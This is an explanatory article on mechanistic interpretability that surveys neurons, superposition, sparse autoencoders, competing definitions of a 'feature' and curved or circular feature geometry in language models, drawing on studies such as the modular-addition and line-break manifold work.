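# What counts as a feature inside a neural network: thresholds, groupings and on/off descriptions of activations

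## Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Because nobody chooses these numbers by hand, a finished network comes without an explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain it by examining the network's internal computations. Such an explanation needs basic units, and researchers call the units they hope to find *features*. Features are roughly the properties of an input that the network represents or computes with, such as "this text is in French" or "a curved edge runs through here". Researchers define the word in different ways, as the next section explains. The favoured candidates for features have also changed, from single neurons to directions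 that run across many neurons, and then to the entries of a list learned by a sparse autoencoder.

### Activations and activation space

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer of 512 neurons produces a list of 512 activations, called the activation vector. This vector represents a point in the layer's activation space, which has 512 dimensions, one for each neuron. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce a separate activation vector for every token at every layer.

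Each neuron is one axis of a layer's activation space. A direction is any fixed vector in that space, and usually mixes many neurons. In a layer of two neurons, (0.6, 0.8) is a direction of length 1. If the two activations are 3 and 4, the activation along that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A researcher can also change the activation along a direction by adding a multiple of the vector to the layer's activations before the later layers run.

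Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the part of the network. In transformers, the design behind current language models, neurons sit in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), where the fixed function acts on each neuron separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this makes the neuron axes meaningful there. The residual stream, a running total to which every block adds its output, has no such step, so its axes are no more special than any other directions.

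### Why single neurons disappointed

Early work on neurons was encouraging. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found families of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. When they optimised an image to excite one of these neurons, the image filled with curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

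The same network contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its optimised images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues rejected the explanation that it responds to some subtle property cats and cars share. They called such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to explain. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine those one at a time. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

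"Unrelated" is a human judgement, however, and in October 2026 Cammarata withdrew his own about the cat-and-car neuron after looking at its images again and deciding that it detects a V shape. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, reports this along with Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which classified about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output) as having one main job, often with small related offshoots. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but oversold, and warns against comparing the 90% with an older figure of 1.7% as if the two measured the same thing. The 90% figure also depends on what counts as related. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which could be counted as one job or three.

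Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a second reason for caution about the standard account in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that together produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement task. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to account almost perfectly for the model's preference for the right verb form, a circuit as small as those built from the best alternative units. Earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's output after its projection back to the residual stream, where the axes mean little, and circuits of those units were about a hundred times larger. Neurons may therefore be better units of analysis than their reputation suggests, although some neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to describe.

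### Superposition

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, meaning that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. People often mistakenly treat "polysemanticity", which is observed in neurons, as a synonym for "superposition", which is a claim about directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons holds two features, with feature 1 along the first axis and feature 2 along the second, so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation is then 0.71 times feature 1 minus 0.71 times feature 2, and the second's is 0.71 times their sum. Both neurons are now polysemantic because they respond to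 both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't overlap, and rotating the space back recovers each one without error.

Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron for reasons unrelated to overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with a different correct next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in that context but must split its probability among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues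 concluded from this and from their own failed attempts that forcing a network to use few neurons at a time will not make the neurons monosemantic.

Superposition arises because a space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. Any further feature must overlap with some of the others, so reading one feature picks up interference from those it overlaps with. This is tolerable if features are rare, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0), independently of each other. A one-dimensional layer stores them as h = f₁ − f₂. Applying ReLU to h reads f₁, and applying it to −h reads f₂.

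| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout fails only in the last row, where the features cancel. A standard measure of its quality is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the quantity being estimated. R² is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. The mean squared error for each feature is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. Two features can therefore share one dimension with little error if they rarely occur together.

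A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, does much worse. The best one for f₁ is p + h/2. With p = 0.01 it gives 0.51 when f₁ alone is on, 0.01 when neither is, and −0.49 when f₂ alone is on. f₁ accounts for exactly half the variance of h, so R² is 1/2 however rare the features are. The ReLU does better because it cuts off the negative interference.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The designer of the toy example chose its features, but a trained network comes with no labels for its features or their directions.

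### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt to find those directions from the activations alone. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries of a long list. These entries are latents, but most of the literature calls them "features", which assumes that a latent counts as a feature.

A researcher first runs the original network over a large body of text and records the activation vector **x** for each token at one chosen place in the network. The SAE then processes each vector as follows.

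1. The encoder computes one score per latent. It multiplies **x** by that latent's own set of weights and adds a constant.
2. A switching rule decides which latents are on. With ReLU, a latent with a negative score gets 0 and any other keeps its score as its magnitude. TopK and JumpReLU, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) names beside ReLU, are other rules, and a later section compares them.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation. Every latent has a direction, and the reconstruction is a constant vector plus the sum of all directions, each multiplied by the magnitude of its latent.

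Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to lower a loss with two parts. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ ‖**d**ᵢ‖,

averaged over tokens, where **x̂** is the reconstruction, fᵢ the magnitude of latent *i* and **d**ᵢ its direction. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes activity, and the number λ sets the exchange rate between them: raise λ and fewer latents switch on, at the price of a worse reconstruction. Without the length ‖**d**ᵢ‖ in the second term, the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking every magnitude and lengthening every direction to match.

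SAEs of this type penalise the magnitude of latent activations, although penalising the number of active latents would be more natural. Barez and colleagues explain that this number stays the same under almost any small change to the weights, so it gives training no gradient to follow. Penalising magnitude also has the side effect of shrinking activations even when a latent clearly should be on.

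The full set of latents and directions is the SAE's dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Widths are large because a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million.

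Two numbers summarise how well such a dictionary performs. L0 is the average number of latents that are on for one token, and it was below 300 for Templeton and colleagues. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, the same R² as before, computed on activations instead of features. Theirs was at least 65%, so the reconstruction missed up to 35% of the variation. Width can overstate the number of useful units, because about 65% of the latents in the widest dictionary never came on in a sample of ten million tokens.

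An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still miss features, as the one-number layer shows. Suppose an SAE with two latents has encoder weights of 1 and −1 and decoder directions of 1 and −1. Its latents are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), the readout in the table, and its reconstruction is ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), which equals h in all four rows. Explained variance is 100%, but when both features are on, both latents are off. The loss compares activations with activations and has no term for features, so it doesn't penalize this error. The same dictionary would fit equally well if the layer held one signed quantity that took the values −1, 0 and 1 as often as h does.

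### Probes, ablation and automated scoring

Researchers therefore use other evidence. Bricken and colleagues examined one latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeded 5. The neuron whose activity tracked the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a study of neurons alone would have missed the specific response to Arabic.

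To learn whether the latent affects the network's output, they ablated it by running the network as far as the MLP layer, subtracting the latent's contribution, and then running the rest. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. This result carries some weight because the SAE was trained only on activations, not on the network's outputs. Arora and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ablation. Zero ablation sets a unit to 0, which may put the network in a state it never otherwise enters, while mean ablation sets the unit to its average over a dataset.

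A probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. To probe for French, researchers collect activations on French and other text and train a simple classifier, often a linear one, to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about whether the text is French, though the network may not use it. Failure doesn't prove that the information is absent. For example, a linear probe for f₁ in the one-number layer can't exceed an R² of 1/2.

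Dictionaries with millions of latents are too big for people to inspect, so a language model often interprets the latents instead. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the usual automated interpretability score. The language model receives examples of text on which a latent is on and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which of a fresh set of sequences will switch the latent on. The score is the fraction of correct predictions, so it does not measure how well the description predicts the strength of the activation.

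An SAE returns units whatever it is trained on, because the researcher sets the number of units before training. Shi and colleagues cite a control in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced both of the large SAE studies above, has since shifted its priorities away from breaking whole networks into components. Bricken and colleagues had asked at the outset whether models are in some sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they left the question open. Because an SAE always returns units, some further criterion is needed to decide which of them, if any, belong to the network itself.

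## What people mean by a feature

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the field has no consensus definition of a feature. Researchers use at least five definitions, and a unit that counts as a feature under one may not count under another. They also use the word both for a part of the network and for what that part represents.

### The part of the network and what it stands for

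Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate these uses with a distinction from the philosophy of representation. The vehicle of a representation is the component that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reserves "feature" for the content, a pattern in the input that a layer encodes. It calls the vector that encodes the pattern the "feature vector" and the number measuring how strongly the pattern is present the "feature activation". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for the vehicle instead. They define a feature as a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin) and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question.

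A claim about a feature can easily shift from one sense to the other. The latent that responds to Arabic script is a vehicle, and its activity on Arabic tokens has been measured. Someone who says "the network has an Arabic feature" may mean only that this latent is active on Arabic tokens, or may mean that the network represents Arabic as such. The second claim needs more evidence, because the latent could stand for particular characters, or for the expectation that more Arabic text will follow. Joshi and colleagues point out that a description can predict when a unit is active without establishing that the unit corresponds to the concept described. The same problem arose with the cat-and-car neuron, where Cammarata changed his mind about the content while the vehicle stayed the same.

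"Feature" can mean either a direction or a property that the network represents, and this ambiguity affects general statements. "Features are directions" is true by definition in the first sense but a hypothesis in the second. Counts are ambiguous too. A sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents has 34 million candidate features in the first sense, but that isn't a count of the properties the network represents.

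### Five definitions

Researchers tend to define features as the computational primitives of the algorithm the network runs. This definition rests on an analogy with reverse engineering. In an informal essay, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features more strictly as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be split into simpler independent factors. The algorithm-based definition is hard to apply because a network may not run one clean algorithm, and researchers may fail to find the algorithm even if it does.

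In practice, people more often mean a salient property of the input that the network represents, where manipulating the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. This covers the latents for languages or dates that SAE studies often show, and Anthropic's recent work also uses the word this way. Features of the network's output are a hard case. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* separates features of the input ("apple") from features of intermediate processing and features of the output ("reach arm"). A probe trained to detect an input property may find a direction only roughly correlated with the output feature, and that direction can predict well but give poor control over behaviour.

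Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered and rejected two definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property humans can understand, would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network discovered before chemists did. They therefore worked with a third definition, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many vision networks above a certain size. A feature in superposition is harder to confirm, because its dedicated neuron exists only in some larger network. Elhage and colleagues expect any given feature to get its own neuron eventually, provided that features differ in importance, but they also expect that arbitrarily large networks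 may keep many of their features in superposition. Evidence can therefore confirm that something is a feature but can never rule it out, because a larger network might have the neuron.

The same work contains a fourth definition, shared by most theoretical studies of superposition, in which the features are the variables that the researcher feeds in. Elhage and colleagues had no ground truth for the features of real data, so they generated inputs **x** and defined the entries xᵢ as the features. Each entry is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compresses **x** into fewer numbers and tries to recover it. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network gave directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three when all the features were always on. All five still counted as features, because this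 definition depends on the data and not on what the network represents. Elhage and colleagues measured the network's representation of each feature separately, by the length of the vector that the network assigns to it.

Barez and colleagues define a feature of a trained network, associated with a concept *c*, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts, and is causally relevant to, the presence or expression of *c*. The structure may be a direction or a low-dimensional curved surface. A concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts. It doesn't need a human name, but Barez and colleagues also describe features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, so it is unclear whether nameless concepts count. They give refusal as a hard case for their definition. Researchers have found one direction in the residual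 stream that can steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures in other layers may do so too. All of them would qualify as features, so finding one doesn't justify calling it *the* refusal feature.

### Red and blue eggs and cubes

The definitions can disagree even when every detail of the network is known. Suppose a network classifies images as red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs or blue eggs. One of its layers has two neurons. The first has activation 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second has activation 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg, so a red cube gives (1, 1) and a blue egg gives (−1, −1). The next layer scores each answer by multiplying the activations by that answer's pair of numbers and adding the results. A red cube scores 2 for "red cube", 0 for the two answers that share one property with it, and −2 for "blue egg".

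Suppose researchers study this network on twenty images. They can describe the layer with two property units (colour and shape), four object units (one for each type) or twenty units (one for each image). All three descriptions rebuild the activations and predict the answer on every image. If somebody wrote the weights by hand to compute colour and shape, the two property units are the variables of the program, so they are the features under the primitive definition. Under the geometric definition, the four object units also count as features, because "red cube" is a concept, its direction predicts red cubes, and adding that direction pushes the network towards the answer "red cube".

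An SAE may find the objects instead of the properties. Its latents can't be negative, so describing the properties takes four latents: red, blue, cube and egg. Two are on for each image, each with magnitude 1 and a direction of length 1, so the sparsity term of the loss is 2λ. Describing the objects also takes four latents, but only one is on for each image. For a red cube, that latent has direction (0.71, 0.71) and magnitude 1.41, so the sparsity term is 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the object dictionary has the lower loss.

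This result generalises because the lengths of several vectors always add up to at least the length of their sum. The sparsity term of a perfect reconstruction therefore can't fall below λ times the length of the activation vector. A single latent pointing straight at the activation reaches that minimum, and a dictionary with one latent per data point can reach it for every data point. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a related example with three colours and three shapes. A wide dictionary could learn the nine combinations, although the network has six underlying units. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* goes further and argues that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

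The three descriptions lie on a spectrum from memorisation, through case analysis, to the primitives of the computation. Case analysis resembles a software testing practice in which testers divide the inputs into classes that should behave alike and check each class. If the network's internal activity differs between the four types of object but hardly varies within each type, a researcher can test a behaviour on four cases instead of on every image. Memorisation can also be the right level of description, for instance for celebrities' birth dates, which a language model probably has to store one by one.

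The choice of description matters most for new inputs. If none of the twenty images shows a blue cube, the property description still predicts that the network will answer "blue cube" when it sees one, and a test could prove this wrong. The object description has no unit for blue cubes, and the twenty-unit description makes no prediction about any new image. The choice of data can also change what counts as irreducible. If all four types are equally common, colour and shape are independent factors, and "red cube" splits into two features. If the data contain only red cubes and blue eggs, colour and shape always go together, so requiring independent factors leaves one feature instead of two.

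### A loop counter

The same essay's author gives an example that separates the primitive definition from the others. Many programs repeat a step and use a counter to track the repetitions. The counter has a simple, discrete role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a reader can understand it only by understanding the program. Nobody has shown that transformers contain such counters within a single pass, but the author argues that there is no reason why they shouldn't, unless transformers can only perform shallow computations.

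| Definition | Is the loop counter a feature? |
|---|---|
| Primitive of the algorithm | Yes, it is one of the program's variables |
| Manipulable property of the input | No, unless any function of the input counts as a property |
| Property that gets a neuron in a large enough network | No, because the definition covers only properties of the input |
| Given variable in a toy model | Only if the designer put it on the list |
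| Geometric structure tied to a concept | Yes, if "repetitions done so far" is a concept and changing the structure changes behaviour |

The usual methods would probably miss a counter that tracks how many times a network has repeated a step. If the network repeats the step equally often for every input, the counter has the same value at a given layer on every input, so an SAE could absorb it into the constant vector and a probe would have no variation to learn from. A less extreme version of the problem affects units that do vary. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes latents that marked singular and plural nouns when small language models handled relative clauses, although the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested a narrower meaning. The essay concludes that a unit's meaning is its use in the network, which may change with context.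 A later review by its author adds that a "concept feature" cannot by itself explain how a network understands a concept, because we would still need to explain how the feature understands it.

### The network that adds on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition offer the best chance of finding true primitives. In the usual task, the network receives two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 58 and must output their sum, subtracting 59 if the sum is 59 or more. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. Researchers found that such networks use a handful of frequencies *k*, all multiples of 2π/59, and for each one place every number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *ka*, sin *ka*). The network can then add two numbers by adding their angles. The score for each candidate answer *c* contains cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.

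The middle step is the hard part because cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)) equals cos *ka* cos *kb* − sin *ka* sin *kb*, so the network seems to need products, which a single ReLU neuron can't compute. The first analysis, in 2023, described the MLP's inputs and outputs and checked on all inputs that the result looks like multiplication, but it did not explain how the neurons multiply. A co-author later guessed that they approximate (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 with straight-line pieces and subtract the second from the first, which gives approximately *xy*.

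Another group then found a different algorithm, which it called "pizza" to distinguish it from the original "clock". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, and the MLP doubles that angle. This group also treated the MLP as a black box and enumerated its outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, opened the box for pizza networks and found that the MLP approximates an integral:

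∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron has its own value of φ, and its contribution is the area of one rectangle under the curve. Together the rectangles add up to the score that the network needs.

This account requires each neuron's output phase to be twice its input phase, and Yip and colleagues found that relationship with an R² above 0.99 in the network they studied most closely. They also derived limits on the MLP's error from the weights without running the network on every pair of inputs. Checking every input takes computation roughly proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights, whereas their check takes computation roughly proportional to the sum of the two. Descriptions on the spectrum from memorisation to primitives can therefore be compared by how much they reduce the computation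 needed to verify what the network does. By this standard, Yip and colleagues regard the earlier brute-force descriptions as giving no understanding of how the MLP works internally.

The history only partly supports the primitive definition. Some of the revisions concern different networks. The first network studied learned how much attention to give each number, while the pizza networks weight both equally. "Doubles an angle" and "sums rectangles" can also both be correct descriptions of a single network, at different levels of detail. Later work has looked for a common description instead of another competing one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) unifies the earlier interpretations by grouping numbers that the network treats as similar. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* describes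 the computation as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders, and reports simpler first-layer neurons than earlier work had found.

The theory of training gives a stronger reason to think that some features belong to the network. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) derived which frequencies a two-layer network learns, and in what order, without inspecting the trained network. They predicted that it would first learn the strongest frequency in the numerical code for its inputs. In a test with three frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, it learned them in that order. The network's neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, which produces the product directly because (*x* + *y*)² contains 2*xy*. Two networks can therefore learn the same frequencies even if their neurons multiply differently.

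### Questions of fact and questions of purpose

The definitions differ in whether a dispute over whether a unit is a feature has a factual answer. In a toy model it does, because the designer wrote the list of features. It also does under the large-network definition, but the answer depends on networks that may not exist. The primitive definition gives one answer only if the network has one privileged level of description. Williams and colleagues doubt that it does, and compare networks to organisms, which biologists explain in terms of organs, cells or molecules without treating one level as the real one. On their view, a researcher who wants to detect deception may need a different decomposition from one who wants to control outputs.

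The manipulable-property and geometric definitions fall between these. A researcher chooses the concept and the intervention to suit a purpose, but whether the unit then predicts the concept and changes the behaviour is a matter of fact. According to Joshi and colleagues, such evidence narrows the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a set that the interactions tried so far can't tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, researchers can't establish that a unit represents sentiment rather than topic without texts in which one changes while the other stays the same.

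## Directions, curves and regions: the shapes a feature can have

A sparse autoencoder gives every latent one fixed direction, and a linear probe looks for one. Both methods therefore treat a feature as a straight line in activation space. The justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state as a formula. Take a list of properties of an input x, such as "is written in French", and let ρⱼ(x) be the number that measures property j. A layer's activation vector **h**(x) satisfies the hypothesis for that list if there are fixed directions **w**ⱼ such that

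**h**(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) **w**ⱼ.

In the layer with red and blue eggs and cubes, for example, colour has the direction (1, 0) and shape has the direction (0, 1), so a red egg has the activation vector 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (1, −1).

The formula describes only how a layer stores the properties, and Shi and colleagues treat reading them back as a separate question.

### One-dimensional features and linear features

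Elhage and colleagues set out the hypothesis in 2022, describing features as directions whose contributions add up. Olah, a co-author, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this description had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, so each has a single direction and varies only in strength.

The second claim is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, which requires two properties. *Composition as addition* means that when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their vectors. *Intensity as scaling* means that strengthening a feature multiplies its vector by a number without changing its direction. Olah considers this claim much deeper than the first. If some features need several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if addition or scaling fails, researchers have to rethink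 basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

A feature with several dimensions can still behave linearly if scaling it changes only its intensity and any change of meaning requires a change of direction. This limits what the usual evidence for the hypothesis can prove. Probing for "Tuesday" and adding a "Tuesday" vector each involve only one direction, so both can succeed whether "Tuesday" is a feature of its own or one point on a larger feature.

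### Days of the week on a circle

Days of the week are the standard example of a multidimensional feature. With the days numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day *d* can be placed on a circle at the point (cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)). Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). They have the same first coordinate, so identifying the day takes both coordinates. Going forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, and the same rotation takes Saturday to Monday. On a straight line numbered 0 to 6, no single shift moves every day forward by two.

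Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that excludes bundles of simpler features. They call a multidimensional feature *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores that measure how reducible a feature is.

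They then grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

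To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Day prompts answered correctly (of 49) | Month prompts answered correctly (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 answers right, so GPT-2 small has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested the circle by patching, which means replacing part of an activation during a run. They trained a probe to find the circle at the token for the starting day, then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. If the question asks for the day two days later, changing Monday to Tuesday should change the answer from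 Wednesday to Thursday. In early layers, patching the circle shifted the models' outputs almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token with the activation from a prompt about the other day.

They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. The results implied that Mistral encodes the day in the angle, as the idea of intensity as scaling requires. These experiments show that the plane of the circle carries information about the day to later layers, but not that the models add days by rotating.

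### A circle made from twelve straight features

A circle can also arise from one-dimensional features. Elhage and colleagues noticed that correlations between features distort the geometry of their toy models, and that correlated features sometimes merge into one. Prieto and colleagues later trained similar small networks to compress twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, so that each tended to occur with its neighbours. When the compressed layer had fewer than six dimensions, the twelve directions formed a circle. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own axis.

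The circle is efficient because interference between neighbours helps. Suppose the twelve features are months, each either on or off. The best linear compression into two dimensions gives month *i* the direction (cos 30°*i*, sin 30°*i*)/√6. The estimate for a month is then the sum of the cosines of the angles between it and each month that is on, divided by six. If only January is on, its estimate is 1/6, or 0.17. If December and February are on too, January's estimate rises to (1 + 2 × 0.87)/6, or 0.46, while July's is −0.46, which a ReLU turns into 0. The squared lengths of the directions add up to 2, compared with 12 if each had length 1, so a training penalty on large weights also favours this arrangement.

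Prieto and colleagues found the same structure in Wikipedia text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage, and January occurred more often with February and December than with August. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, arranged the months in a circle using these records alone. A network trained to compress the records learned a similar circle. A linear decoder recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98, so twelve ordinary directions described the months well.

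A circular plot can't show whether a network has one two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional ones. This result is compatible with the patching experiments, because a language model could learn the circle from word statistics and still use it for arithmetic.

### A curve that a model computes with

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, provide stronger evidence for a curved feature. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out how many characters are in the current line. In one prompt the limit is 50 characters, the line has 42 and the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit because it needs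 a space before it.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged an early layer's activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is one-dimensional.

A curve has two advantages over a line. It can keep 150 positions distinguishable using vectors of similar length, whereas a line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between positions. A linear operation can also rotate a curve. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width on a second curve. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Because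 the rotation is the same for all counts, this works for any line width. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a precise estimate of the space left.

Two interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break after "called" in the aluminum prompt.

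Ten latents that are active over overlapping ranges of the count carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object, but say that the latents carry a "complexity tax" because they split one rotation into many interactions between separate units. They found the curve only after studying the latents, since their first attempts with one-dimensional probes had made little progress.

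In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) propose a tool that could find such shapes more directly. Each latent in their autoencoder multiplies two linear functions of the activation, and combinations of latents can describe curved surfaces. They used the autoencoder's weights alone to find, for example, a subspace in which the first digits of years form a circle. The tool allows a unit to be curved, but someone must still check whether the network treats that curved shape as a unit.

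### Telling one curve from many directions

Olah suspects that any multidimensional feature can be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, so choosing between the descriptions is partly a matter of which is more natural. He proposed continuity as evidence for a single multidimensional feature. For example, if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the days have meaning too. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

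*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Time of day moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model encoded clock time almost entirely outside the circle's plane.

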